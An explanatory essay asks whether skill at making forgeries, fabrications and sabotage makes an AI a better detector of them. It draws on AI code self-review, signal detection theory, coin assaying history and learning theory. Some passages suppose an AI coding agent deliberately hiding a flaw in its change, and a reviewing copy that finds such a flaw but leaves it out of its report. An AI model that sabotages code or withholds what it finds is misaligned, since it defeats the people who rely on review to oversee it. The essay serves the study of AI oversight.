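# Does skill at producing deceptive artifacts make an AI a better detector of them?

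## What is being asked, and the argument for "yes"

Many people assume that whoever can make a convincing fake can also spot one, an old belief about forgers, liars and thieves. The assumption now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems produce large amounts of text, code and data, which other AI systems, often copies of the same one, then check. If skill at deceiving brings skill at detecting deception, any system that is good at the first can also do this checking well, but otherwise the checks may be much weaker than they look.

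Programming offers a concrete case. Claude Code is a coding tool from the AI company Anthropic, and Claude, the company's language model, writes about 90 percent of the tool's own code, according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. Once Claude has finished a change, a second agent reads the changed lines in a fresh context, meaning that it starts without the conversation in which the first agent wrote them. Claude has reviewed and fixed most changes at least once before any person looks. The reason is volume: Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, which announced a review product, put the growth in code output per engineer at 200 percent in a year. Other firms work the same way. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 47 percent said that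 their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.)

Now suppose the first agent deliberately hid a flaw in its change. The reviewer is in effect a copy of the writer and could have written the same flaw, so it may check the right places. Or whatever made the flaw look safe to the writer may also make it look safe to the reviewer.

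A hidden flaw of this kind is one type of deceptive artifact, which is anything a person or system makes so that others will mistake it for something else. A *forgery* has a false origin, like an essay written by a language model that a student hands in as their own. A *fabrication* has false content: a lie, or a table of measurements from an experiment that nobody ran. *Sabotage* is work that looks sound but contains a deliberate flaw, such as a payment routine that passes all its tests but skips the permission check for one particular account. An honest bug is not sabotage, and the distinction matters here because much of what researchers know about AI code review concerns honest bugs. For example, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave Claude models patches that pass a project's usual tests but fail stricter ones, and they point out that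 nobody built those patches to deceive.

### Three questions in one slogan

The saying "It takes a thief to catch a thief" has a British counterpart, "poachers turned gamekeepers". *You can't kid a kidder* (Wright, Berry and Bird, 2012) illustrates the idea with Frank Abagnale, the confidence trickster who became a fraud consultant to the FBI. The paper calls the underlying assumption widespread but, at least for lying, untested. The assumption is hard to test partly because the saying covers three different questions.

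The question can be read in three ways. The first is about *correlation*, or whether good producers tend to be good detectors. A researcher can test this by ranking a group of people or models by how well they fool others, ranking them again by how well they spot fakes, and comparing the rankings. The second is about *transfer*, or whether training in production improves detection. A researcher can test this by training a single system to make better fakes and measuring how well it detects them before and after. The third is about *reuse*, or whether an engineer can build a detector out of a generator, a model that produces artifacts. The generator need not be good at judging, since the engineer may just use its internal workings as parts.

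The correlation between the two skills is enough for a company choosing among existing reviewers. But a laboratory deciding whether to teach its reviewer to write sabotage needs to know whether that skill transfers to detecting it, and the correlation doesn't establish that.

The best-known "yes" in AI answers the question about reuse. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles to order. The best other detectors they tried told machine-written news from human news with 73 percent accuracy, while Grover itself, turned into a detector, reached 92 percent. They concluded that Grover was the best defence against its own articles. This result supports building a detector from a generator, but it leaves open whether more practice at writing fake news would have made Grover a better detector.

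Correlation is the easiest of the three to find and to misread. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, write solutions to 116 programming problems and then review each other's drafts without running them. Working alone, Claude solved 91.4 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71.6 percent. Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's drafts to 89.7 percent, while GPT-5.5's review lowered Claude's to 82.8 percent. The model that wrote better solutions was therefore also the better reviewer. But a reviewer in this set-up returns a finished program, so a strong one can discard a bad draft and solve the problem afresh. Claude's reviews may have been better just because Claude is better at solving programming problems.

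The general-ability confound arises because AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on most others. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75 percent of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten standard tests. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), the figure for a set of frontier models is 79.4 percent. Suppose general ability explains 75 percent of the variation in production skill and the same share in detection skill, and that what remains of each is unrelated to the other. The correlation between the two skills is then √0.75 × √0.75, or 0.75, which is strong. Yet training that improves only the part specific to production would leave detection unchanged.

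However, general ability does not account for every skill. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), scores on a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.04), even though scores on most of the other tests rise and fall together. A model's skill at reviewing can also differ from its skill at writing. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether their own new version still behaved like the original. They approved 83 (31.7 percent) of the 262 versions that did not. One model altered the behaviour in 65 percent of its rewrites and approved none of those errors, while another altered it in 42 percent and approved all of them. Among people, Wright and colleagues found that better liars were somewhat better at catching lies and that neither skill was correlated with IQ, so any confound need not be intelligence.

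Distinguishing transfer between production and detection from general ability therefore requires either an experiment that trains production and holds the rest fixed, or a comparison between systems of similar general ability.

### Measuring the skill: d′ and AUC

A judge who calls everything fake catches every fake, so any useful measure of detection skill has to discount that kind of success. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, provides two such measures.

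Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, explains the idea with a walker on a foggy night who thinks that someone is approaching. The sounds and shapes provide evidence whose strength varies from one occasion to the next but is higher on average when someone is there. The walker says "yes" whenever it passes some threshold. Similarly, a judge of fakes finds each item more or less suspicious and flags those above a threshold. The results depend on how far apart fakes and genuine items lie on the scale of suspicion, and on where the judge sets the threshold. A judge can therefore catch many fakes either by distinguishing them well from genuine items or by setting a low threshold.

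The measure d′ ("d-prime") isolates the distance. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formula:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

H is the hit rate, the share of fakes that the judge flags, and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine items that it flags. The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.6) is about 0.25 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A d′ of 0 means that the judge cannot tell fakes from genuine items.

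A judge who flags 60 percent of fakes and 40 percent of genuine items has a d′ of 0.253 − (−0.253), or about 0.51. A more suspicious judge who flags 80 percent of fakes and 60 percent of genuine items has a d′ of 0.842 − 0.253, or about 0.59. Most of the second judge's extra catches come from a lower threshold for flagging items. On an even mix of fakes and genuine items, both judges are right exactly 60 percent of the time.

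AUC, short for "area under the curve", expresses the same ability as the probability that the detector finds a random fake more suspect than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Researchers usually compute AUC from graded scores, but Stanislaw and Todorov also show how to estimate it from d′, and the table does this for the two judges and for a real case. The real case is a study by Shen and colleagues, in which three Claude models at three levels of effort rejected wrong patches in 205 of 495 reviews and correct patches in 27 of 315.

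| Judge | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | d′ | Estimated AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| More suspicious colleague | 80% | 60% | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Claude reviewers (Shen and colleagues) | 41% | 9% | 1.15 | 0.79 |

The Claude reviewers catch the smallest share of bad items but are the best at telling bad from good, because they rarely reject good work. They may still not be an adequate safeguard, since every combination of model and effort let through at least 45 percent of the wrong patches.

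The reviewers' row is rough because it pools nine settings. More generally, d′ is unaffected by the judge's leaning toward one answer only if suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of item. Stanislaw and Todorov regard the equal spread as particularly doubtful.

The same arithmetic can measure skill at producing lies. Wright and colleagues calculated a d′ for each liar from listeners' verdicts. A lower d′ meant that the person's lies were harder to tell from their truths.

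### Four premises

The argument for "yes" sounds like common sense, and people seldom spell it out. It needs four premises:

1. Making a fake and spotting one draw on the same knowledge.
2. Knowledge that serves to make a fake can run in reverse to spot one.
3. The fakes that the detector meets resemble those it would make itself.
4. The detector reports what it finds.

Skill at producing deceptive artifacts transfers to detecting them if four premises hold: training in production adds to the AI's knowledge of fakes, that knowledge also helps with detection, it applies to the fakes the AI actually encounters, and nothing prevents the AI from reporting what it finds. The two skills could be correlated even if all four premises were false, because general ability could improve both.

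The first premise has considerable support. Wright and colleagues note that psychologists' models of lying and of lie detection involve some of the same faculties, including the ability to picture what another person is thinking. The overlap is clearer in code. To hide a flaw, a programmer has to know what the routine should do, what the tests cover and what a tired reviewer skims, and a reviewer needs the same facts to find it. But a model can have knowledge without using it. In *Broken by Default* (2026), researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a theorem-proving program had shown to be vulnerable to attack, and asked the model that wrote each piece to review it for security problems. The models identified 70 of them, or 78.7 percent, so they had much of the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it when writing the code. A model could also apply such knowledge when writing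 code and fail to apply it when reviewing.

Much of the second premise's appeal comes from how language models work. A language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a text continues. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1. After "The parcel arrived", a model might give "late" a probability of 0.2, "yesterday" 0.1 and "purple" almost nothing. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

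The same probabilities can be used to score a text that somebody else has written. A program goes through the text, records the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and multiplies these to get the probability of the whole text. Three tokens at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, for example, give 0.01. In practice, programmers add logarithms instead, because the product for a full page is too small to handle. A model's own writing tends to consist of tokens to which it gives high probability, so the probabilities it uses to write can also be used to recognise what it wrote.

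For forgeries, this makes the second premise seem to follow almost automatically, but a probability alone does not show that an item is fake. The judge in Landy's account compares how likely the evidence is if the item is fake with how likely it is if the item is genuine. A generator supplies only the first likelihood. For example, a language model is very likely to write "Thank you for your email", but so is a person. The probability is less useful for detecting fabrications and sabotage, because it reflects how expected a sentence's wording is, and a false sentence can be as expected as a true one.

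The third premise seems safest when the detector is a copy of the producer, as in the Claude Code case. But that similarity can make honest mistakes harder to catch, because they often come from something the writer did not know, and a copy does not know it either. When Xiang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 review its own drafts, it repaired three of the ten that failed and broke three that had worked. GPT-5.5 gained more from reviewing itself, going from 71.6 to 84.5 percent, so shared ignorance does not fully explain how well self-review works. A deliberate flaw comes from something the writer did know, and the copy knows it too. The argument for "yes" is therefore more plausible for sabotage than for ordinary bugs, provided that the saboteur resembles the reviewer. A person, or a model from another company, may hide flaws where the reviewer would never have thought to put them.

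The last premise is easy to overlook because a thermometer or a metal detector can't withhold what it detects. A language model's answer can depend on the context in which it is asked. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code patches they had written. In a fresh context the AUC was 0.99, so a failing patch almost always received a lower rating than a working one. When the model rated the patch in the same turn it wrote it, the AUC fell to 0.89, mostly because bad patches got higher ratings. The fresh context in the Claude Code team's procedure should remove much of that effect, but it wouldn't stop a reviewer from finding a flaw in a copy's work and leaving it out of the report.

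## Coin testers: knowing how fakes are made versus having an independent test

People who handled coins for a living had to tell genuine ones from fakes. Some learned the forgers' methods to know where to look. Others measured a property of the coin that a forger could not match without giving up the profit. Skill at making fakes could plausibly help with the first approach, but it has almost nothing to do with the second.

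### Learning from other people's fakes

Much of the trade in the ports of nineteenth-century China used foreign silver dollars, and counterfeits were common. Banks and large merchant houses employed specialists called shroffs to check every dollar they received. Giles's *A Glossary of Reference* describes many shroffing schools in Canton, where teachers kept bad dollars for their pupils to practise on. Illustrated manuals showed how forgers scooped the silver out of a coin and filled it with copper or lead, and how native milling differed from foreign.

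The manuals were very detailed. *The Secrets of Silver* (1826) has 45 headings, including "plug lead", "thin-skin copper" and "copper covered with silver", according to *Organized Chaos*, JEAN Digital's article on the marks that Chinese merchants punched into foreign coins. Another manual lists nine things to check, including the rim, weight and sound.

Visualizing Language Contact's *Shroff* relates that Alfred Weatherhead, a government clerk in Hong Kong in the 1850s, thought shroffs almost impossible to deceive, which he put down to a sense of touch "sharpened by constant practice". Giles was less impressed, because shroffs claimed to sort good dollars into three qualities but would refuse to accept as first class a coin that had been paid out as first class perhaps the day before. That casts doubt on their grading of good silver, but they could still have been very good at finding lead.

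None of these accounts describes the pupils making bad dollars. They needed a supply of known fakes, which engineers also use to train many AI detectors. Collectors still learn this way. A 2024 class in the American Numismatic Association's *Counterfeit Detection* programme offered students hundreds of recent Chinese-made counterfeits to handle. So even where detection depends on knowing the forger's methods, a tester can learn them by studying fakes that somebody else made.

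Knowledge of how fakes are made goes out of date. Forgers kept changing their methods, and merchants in Fujian and Guangdong, with thousands of deals a day, had no time to check each coin for dozens of known tricks. They hammered large marks into the coins, which exposed any copper or lead underneath. Merchants around Soochow (now Suzhou) preferred small marks that spared the silver, and heavily marked dollars traded there at about 20 percent less. JEAN Digital identifies this region as the centre of counterfeiting. On one surviving fake of an 1810 Spanish dollar, the forger added small Soochow-style marks so that the coin would seem to have already passed inspection.

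### Tests that take no account of the forger

Hammering a dollar is a version of a much older test, the test cut. An Athenian law of 375/4 BC, translated in Attic Inscriptions Online's *Law on approvers (dokimastai) of silver coinage, 375/4 BC*, required a public tester to sit in the city and examine silver coins. If a coin had a core of bronze or lead, the tester had to cut it through on the spot, and the city confiscated it. For the port of Piraeus, the Council was to appoint or buy a public slave to do the job. The law did not require testers to have any experience of forging. It did give them a reason to report what they found, since a tester who stayed away or did not test according to the law received fifty lashes.

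A test cut works because a plated coin is silver only on the surface. A forger could pass the test by using silver throughout, but then the forgery would save no money. It was cheaper to fake the cut. Leu Numismatik's *A fake test cut!* (2022) describes a plated Athenian coin from the 430s or 420s BC whose maker cut into the base metal first and then silvered the whole coin, including the cut. A tester who trusted that cut would still have been judging the coin by its surface. Somebody later made a real cut and exposed the core.

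The touchstone does less damage. The tester rubs the object on a fine-grained stone and compares the streak with those left by needles of known alloy, such as the set in the Science Museum Group's *Touchstone and gold alloy needles*. Testers at the Goldsmiths' Company Assay Office in London also put chemicals on the streak and watch the reaction, but the office's *The Hallmarking Process* describes the result as only an initial indication. The test also samples only the metal that rubs off, so a thick enough plating could hide what is underneath.

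Cupellation goes further and takes the metal apart. The assayer, a specialist who measures the precious metal in an alloy, weighs a small sample of gold and adds two to three times as much silver as the gold it should contain. The assayer then wraps everything in lead foil and heats it to 1,100°C in a porous cup, the cupel. The lead and the other base metals oxidise or soak into the cup, leaving a bead of gold and silver. The assayer rolls the bead thin and puts it in nitric acid, which dissolves the silver. What remains is gold, and the rest is division:

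$$\text{fineness} = \frac{\text{mass of gold left}}{\text{mass of original sample}}$$

A sample of 200 milligrams that leaves 75 milligrams of gold is 37.5 percent gold, the standard for 9 carat. The method is accurate to about one part in a thousand.

This takes skill with furnaces and scales. The Sheffield Assay Office's *From the Bible to State of the Art* (2019) lists the factors its staff have to balance, including the proportion of added silver, the position of the cup in the furnace and the thickness of the rolled bead. They also include at least two samples of 99.99 percent pure gold in every batch to check that the process is working. An assayer who had never seen a forgery could do all of this. It doesn't matter whether the forger plugged the object, plated it or mixed in copper, as long as the sample includes some of the bad metal.

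An assay can't catch one kind of fake, a coin that a counterfeiter strikes in metal of full weight and purity. Such a coin passes because only its origin is false.

### The Trial of the Pyx

England made the assay a routine check on its own mint through the Trial of the Pyx, which dates from the thirteenth century and tests coins whether or not anyone suspects a problem. The Royal Mint's *Trial of the Pyx Since 1282* explains that staff take coins at random from every batch throughout the year, seal them in bags of 50 and lock them in chests. Jurors from the Goldsmiths' Company, a London guild, then pick some of these coins at random, and the Assay Office measures them. The verdict follows about three months later. The latest, on 7 May 2026, was a pass for 7,838 submitted coins, according to the Goldsmiths' Company's *Chancellor receives positive Verdict at Mansion House* (2026).

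Random sampling has a strength and a weakness that simple arithmetic brings out. If a share p of all coins is bad and the office tests n of them at random, the chance that it misses every bad one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The chance that 300 tests find no bad coins is about 5 percent if one coin in a hundred is bad, and 97 percent if one in ten thousand is. A mint that skimped on the metal in every coin would almost certainly fail, whatever method it used, but somebody who slipped in a few bad coins would probably get away with it.

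The measurement also needs a correct standard. Jurors compare the coins with an official trial plate, and in 1710, when Isaac Newton ran the Mint, they found its gold coins below standard. Newton examined the plate and wrote in his *Report of Sir Isaac Newton to the Lords Commissioners* that it was finer than the previous plate, which was itself slightly too fine. The coins had failed because the plate was too pure, and the Royal Mint Museum calls the jury's judgement mistaken.

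### Newton and the coiner who offered to help

A decade or so earlier, Newton had dealt with William Chaloner, who offered the Mint the expertise that the saying about poachers and gamekeepers recommends. Chaloner had given up japanning (a kind of lacquer work) for counterfeiting coins and became "very expert in his new trade", in the words of the catalogue entry for Newton's *Chaloner's Case*. In the late 1690s he told a committee of the House of Commons what was wrong with the Mint and how to fix it.

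His printed proposal, *The Defects in the present Constitution of the Mint* (online at the Newton Project), is a good piece of security analysis. He argued that workers at the Mint could not catch each other's faults because each understood only one step of coining. He wanted an officer who understood every step to supervise the work, test the finished coins and report monthly on oath. He also wanted a groove in the edge of the coin, which a counterfeiter could not reproduce by casting. The design was to be in such high relief that only a press of a ton weight, or one driven by horses, wind or water, could strike it. At the time, he said, a smith could stamp a passable coin with a three-pound hammer.

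This is the best evidence in the story that knowing how to make fakes is useful. But Chaloner mostly offered a way to make coins harder to copy. Once he had described the groove, the Mint didn't need him to produce it. In *Newton's response to Chaloner petition to Parliament*, Newton says he refused to take Chaloner to the workmen, asked him for directions instead and got none. Newton then had the workmen groove some half-crowns, shillings and sixpences without Chaloner's help.

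Newton also thought Chaloner wanted the job of supervisor so that he could get tools out of the Tower of London, where the Mint was, and pass them to his partner Thomas Holloway, who would counterfeit the improved coins. According to Newton's account in *Chaloner's Case*, published by the Newton Project, Chaloner had tried something similar before. To get a spy into the Mint, he had recommended a fellow coiner to the Warden as the best man to catch coiners. If that is true, the man he recommended would have known a great deal but kept it from the Mint.

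Nearly all of this comes from the prosecutor, whose file largely summarises the confessions of other coiners. In his own petition, Chaloner said that people at the Mint paid others to draw him into coining. He also changed his account of his skills. He had told Parliament that he could make a medal nobody could counterfeit, but in *William Chaloner's Letter to Isaac Newton*, probably from January 1699, he swore that he had never worked at the goldsmith's trade and could not do one sort of engraving to save his life. He was executed that March. Newton, who could not forge a shilling himself, had built the case by getting coiners to tell him what they knew.

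### Forgers who became experts

Governments have also knowingly hired counterfeiters. Some of the first ten people in the United States Secret Service, founded in 1865 to suppress false banknotes, were reformed counterfeiters, according to an internal history on DocsTeach. By 1869 the service had arrested more than 200 people, but the history doesn't give the number of arrests made by the former counterfeiters. Their value may also have come from the people they knew rather than from an ability to spot fake notes.

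The usual modern example is Frank Abagnale, whom Wright and colleagues used to illustrate the belief. Penguin Random House's author page, *Frank Abagnale*, describes him as one of the world's most respected authorities on fraud and forgery. Much of the story behind that reputation has been discredited. WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?* reports that the journalist Alan Logan searched public records and found that Abagnale was in prison for most of the time he was supposedly on the run, from age 16 to 20. Newspapers had debunked some of his claims as early as 1978, when a Pan Am spokesman denied that Abagnale had ever passed $2.5 million in bad cheques. In Logan's account, Abagnale stole about $1,200 from a family in Baton Rouge. Abagnale told WHYY that Logan's book did not merit a comment.

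Abagnale has given guest lectures at the FBI's academy, but Logan says the bureau has never stated publicly what else he did for it. Abagnale clearly persuaded many people of a false life story, so he may well be a gifted liar, but nobody seems to have measured whether he is unusually good at detecting other people's frauds.

Even accurate stories of this sort would be weak evidence, because we tend to hear the ones that entertain. Suppose 50 of 1,000 counterfeiters and 50 of 1,000 bank clerks have a gift for spotting fakes. Skill at making fakes would then be unrelated to skill at spotting them, but we would hear more about the gifted counterfeiters because their stories make better films. The stories also leave out forgers who are never caught, and those may be the best forgers.

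The Mexican potter Brígido Lara is a more useful case, because other people have checked some of his judgements. For about twenty years he made figures in pre-Hispanic styles, which dealers sold as ancient. In 1974 the police arrested him for trafficking in antiquities. According to Radio Ambulante's *Mud Man*, Mario Navarrete, an archaeologist who had handled genuine pieces for almost ten years, examined the fragments and told the court they were genuine. Lara had clay brought to the jail and made a figure there to prove the work was his. The Xalapa museum of anthropology then hired him to restore its ceramics and, according to Lerner's *Brigído Lara* (2001), to look for forgeries in its collection.

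In the 1980s Lara recognised several newly bought figures as his own, and he also claimed three in the Dallas Museum of Art. The museum tested them by thermoluminescence, which estimates when clay was last fired from the light it gives off when reheated, and all three turned out to be modern. Lara had identified fakes that people who had studied genuine figures had missed. Lerner suggests that archaeologists missed them because they had concentrated on which gods the figures showed and paid little attention to raw materials, whereas Lara knew his clays but not which ornament belonged to which god.

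But the museum's current director told Radio Ambulante that Lara has claimed pieces known to come from excavations. Lara also says he made a wind god, now in New York's Metropolitan Museum, that Nelson Rockefeller bought when Lara was eight. These look like false alarms, and without a count of them nobody can work out his d′. The three confirmed hits in Dallas were all his own work, so they don't show that he could recognise another forger's.

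Measurement also could not settle every case, though an assay nearly does for metal. Specialists quoted by D Magazine regarded thermoluminescence dating as uncertain. Lara says he made a clay figure of a man in a Chilean museum, which had come with a laboratory certificate dating it to between 650 and 1450. The laboratory had sampled one foot and the head. When an earthquake broke the figure into 135 pieces in 1985, restorers found that its left arm was a modern addition, filled with plaster and wire mesh.

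## Producing and judging as separate problems in theory

Brígido Lara may have recognised his own figures because he was so good at making them, or because he remembered them. We can't tell which from his story. A mathematician can separate the two explanations by specifying exactly what a producer knows and how much computing it can do. Learning theory is the branch of computer science that studies what any program could learn from examples. Several of its results test the second premise of the argument for "yes", that knowledge used to make a fake can be used in reverse to spot one, and they show that it is false as a general rule.

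### Drawing an item and computing its probability

A *distribution* is a source that produces different items with different probabilities. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes two things a program might learn to do with a distribution. A *generator* turns random bits, such as coin flips, into items, producing each item as often as the source does. An *evaluator* computes the probability that the source would produce a given item. A forger needs a generator, while a judge who wants to compare how probable an item would be if fake and if genuine needs an evaluator.

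With unlimited time, anyone who has a generator can use it as an evaluator by running it on every possible sequence of random bits and counting how many produce the item. But as Tewari (2025) points out in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, the work grows exponentially with the number of bits. A hundred bits already allow more than 10³⁰ sequences. The important question is therefore whether a faster method always exists.

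Kearns and colleagues found a source that is easy to imitate but almost certainly has no efficient method for computing how probable a given output is. A small version has three hidden coins and three lamps. Each lamp is wired to a different pair of coins and lights up if at least one of the two lands heads. To imitate this source, you flip three coins and set the lamps accordingly. Computing the probability that all three lamps light up is harder. Each lamp lights up three times in four, but because the lamps share coins, they aren't independent, and you can't just multiply their probabilities to get (3/4)³, or about 0.42. Going through the eight ways the coins can land shows that all three lamps light up in four of them (three heads, or two heads and a tail), so the probability is 0.5.

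Suppose there are 100 coins, and lamps connect an arbitrary selection of pairs. Producing a pattern still takes only 100 flips. To find the probability that every lamp lights up, you have to count how many of the roughly 10³⁰ possible sequences of flips give no lamp two tails. Some selections have a regular structure that makes the counting easy, but computer scientists believe that no efficient method works for all of them. Kearns and colleagues used this counting problem to prove that sources of this kind, with up to three coins per lamp, have no efficient evaluator unless a whole class of counting problems, known as #P, is much easier than expected.

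Kearns and colleagues also showed that a program can work out the wiring just by watching the lamps, as long as each lamp depends on only a few coins. In the small version, each lamp is dark a quarter of the time, so it must depend on two coins. Any two lamps are both dark an eighth of the time, so together they depend on three coins and must share one. All three lamps are also dark together an eighth of the time, so there are only three coins in total. A program that has learned the wiring knows exactly how the patterns arise and can imitate the source perfectly, yet for a large set of lamps it can't feasibly compute how probable a given pattern is.

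A judge can still easily check whether a lamp pattern is possible by assuming tails for every coin wired to a dark lamp and heads for the rest, then seeing whether the right lamps light up. With three coins, for example, one lit lamp and two dark ones is impossible because the two dark lamps together require all three coins to be tails. The judge can therefore reject crude fakes. It can also estimate the probability of a common pattern by running the generator a few thousand times. But when a rare pattern could have come from either a forger or the genuine source, the judge can't work out which is more likely.

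### Judging without being able to produce

People often expect judging to be easier than producing. Xiao (2010), in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, gives the usual analogy that recognising pleasing music is much easier than composing it. Naor (1996), in *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, proved that this can be true of probability distributions by constructing a class of them for which a program can learn an efficient evaluator but can't feasibly produce a generator. As Tewari explains, anyone can compute an item's probability from public information, but producing new valid items requires inverting a cryptographic function, which is believed to be infeasible without a secret key.

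Digital signatures offer a simpler example. Suppose a bank gives each certificate a serial number, chosen at random from 10³⁰ possibilities, and a code computed from that number with a secret key. Only one code fits each number, and anyone can use a public key to check whether a code fits. A certificate with the right code then has a probability of one in 10³⁰, and one with a wrong code has a probability of zero. So everyone has a perfect evaluator, but only the bank can issue a new certificate. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) applies this idea to text. The program signs the text with a secret key as it writes, and anyone with the public key can check where the text came from without being able to sign text themselves.

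One result does support a link between the two skills. Xiao proved that if a program could learn to imitate every source that a reasonably small circuit can produce, it would also be possible to learn to judge, meaning to predict labels such as "pleasing" from labelled examples. This is because such an imitator could work backwards from a circuit's output to its input. That ability would also break much of modern cryptography, so few computer scientists expect such an imitator to exist. For particular kinds of source, Xiao showed that creating can be easy while judging is hard, under standard cryptographic assumptions. An AI that is good at producing a particular kind of fake therefore needn't be good at judging.

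### Producing valid strings without identifying the language

An older line of theory does not use probabilities. In 1967 Mark Gold asked whether a learner could identify a language, meaning a set of valid strings, from examples alone. An opponent secretly picks a language from a known list of candidates and shows the learner its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as each appears eventually. After every string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner *identifies the language in the limit* if, from some point on, its guesses are always right. Gold proved that for some quite simple lists, no learner can do this.

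Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task. The learner has to produce strings it hasn't yet seen, rather than name the language, and it succeeds if, from some point on, all its strings belong to the language. It gets no feedback on whether they do. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that a learner can do this for any collection of infinite languages that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

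In one of their examples, each language is a set of evenly spaced integers that goes up for ever and may or may not have a lowest number. Suppose the learner has seen 5 and 11. The spacing must divide 6, so the learner can produce valid numbers for ever by continuing in steps of 6, to 17, 23, 29 and so on. But the spacing could be 1, 2, 3 or 6, and the language could start at 5, start at some lower number, or have no lowest number. Further examples will eventually reveal the spacing, but no learner can be sure of eventually settling on the right answer about the lower end, because a number lower than any seen so far may still appear.

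For lists in general, the learner looks for candidates that contain all the examples shown so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. Each of these candidates therefore lies inside the one before. The learner searches further down the list as the game goes on and always takes its next string from the innermost candidate it has found. After enough examples, the true language is always one of these candidates, so the innermost is either the true language or part of it. From then on, every string it produces is valid, even though the learner can't tell which candidate is the true language.

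Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas point out in *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) that the definition allows the learner to use only a small part of the language, because its strings have to be valid but need not cover everything. That is enough for a forger, who needs only one design that passes, whereas a tester has to judge every item presented.

### Detecting false output

The same game can represent the tester's problem. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked when a program can detect *hallucinations*, fluent but false statements from a language model. Here the true language is the set of all true statements, and each candidate on the list is a way the world might be. The detector receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model under test would produce any given statement.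 It must eventually settle on the right verdict, which is "sound" if everything the model would produce is true and "faulty" otherwise. Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can do this for exactly those lists from which a learner can identify the language.

To see why, let integers stand for statements, and start with two candidates: all the integers, or only those from 0 up. The model under test can produce any integer, so it is sound in the first case and faulty in the second. The detector can output "faulty" until a negative number appears and "sound" from then on. It will eventually be right, but it can never be certain that the model is faulty, because a negative number may still appear.

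If the possible languages also include "from −1 up", "from −2 up" and so on without end, the opponent can show 0, 1, 2 and so on until the detector outputs "faulty". The detector must do so eventually, because the language may be "from 0 up". The opponent then shows −1 and continues upwards until the detector outputs "faulty" again, as it must in case the language is "from −1 up". The opponent repeats this with −2, −3 and so on. If this never ends, the opponent will have shown every integer, so the language is "all integers" and the model is sound, but the detector keeps outputting "faulty" for ever. So whatever the detector's strategy, the opponent can choose a language and an order of examples that defeat it.

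Producing valid output from this list is trivial. If a candidate contains a number, it also contains every higher number, so the learner only has to name a number higher than any it has seen.

Labelled fakes remove the obstacle. Suppose the detector sees every integer in turn, each labelled "valid" or "invalid". For each item labelled "invalid", called a *negative example*, the detector checks whether the model would produce it. The detector outputs "sound" until it finds one that the model would produce, and "faulty" from then on. If the language is "from −1 up", for example, the item −2 with the label "invalid" exposes a model that would produce −2. Karbasi and colleagues proved that this works for every list. The detector doesn't use the list, and it doesn't need to be able to produce valid or invalid statements itself, but it does need somebody to supply known fakes, like the bad dollars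 that teachers in Canton kept for their pupils.

Whether examples are labeled matters, as well as whether they include fakes. In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a learner that sees pairs of items and knows only that one item in each pair is valid. The learner might manage to sort the items into two groups but still not know which group is valid. Li and colleagues proved that when the data contain no errors, a learner can identify fewer kinds of list from such pairs than from valid items alone. A detector that has seen many fakes can therefore be worse off than one that has seen only genuine items. If some of the data are wrong, however, pairs can be more useful than valid items alone.

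### Skill and private information

A producer often knows things about its own work that have nothing to do with skill. This is clear with a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random number, the *seed*, into a long string that looks random. A toy version multiplies the seed by 5, adds 3, keeps the remainder after dividing by 16, and repeats with the result. A seed of 7 gives 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on.

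Suppose Ann and Ben have the same generator and are equally good at using it. Ann picks a secret seed, generates a string from it and mixes that string in with truly random ones. She can find it again by running the generator on her seed and comparing the results. Ben has to try every possible seed. That is easy with the toy version, which has only 16 seeds. A 128-bit seed has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer testing a billion billion per second would need roughly ten trillion years to try them all.

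There is also no cleverer way, because by definition no efficient program can distinguish a pseudorandom generator's output from true randomness. Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but modern cryptography assumes that they do. *Let Watermarks Speak* (2024) relies on this property to hide a mark in a language model's text. Ann's AUC is therefore practically 1 on her own strings and 0.5, or guessing, on Ben's, and Ben's results are the reverse. The two are equally good producers and differ as detectors only in which seed each of them kept.

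Watermarking uses this difference. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes an ideal watermark as one that lets the holder of a secret key trace text to the model, while the text looks like the model's ordinary output to everyone else. Building a better language model would not help a rival without the key find such a watermark.

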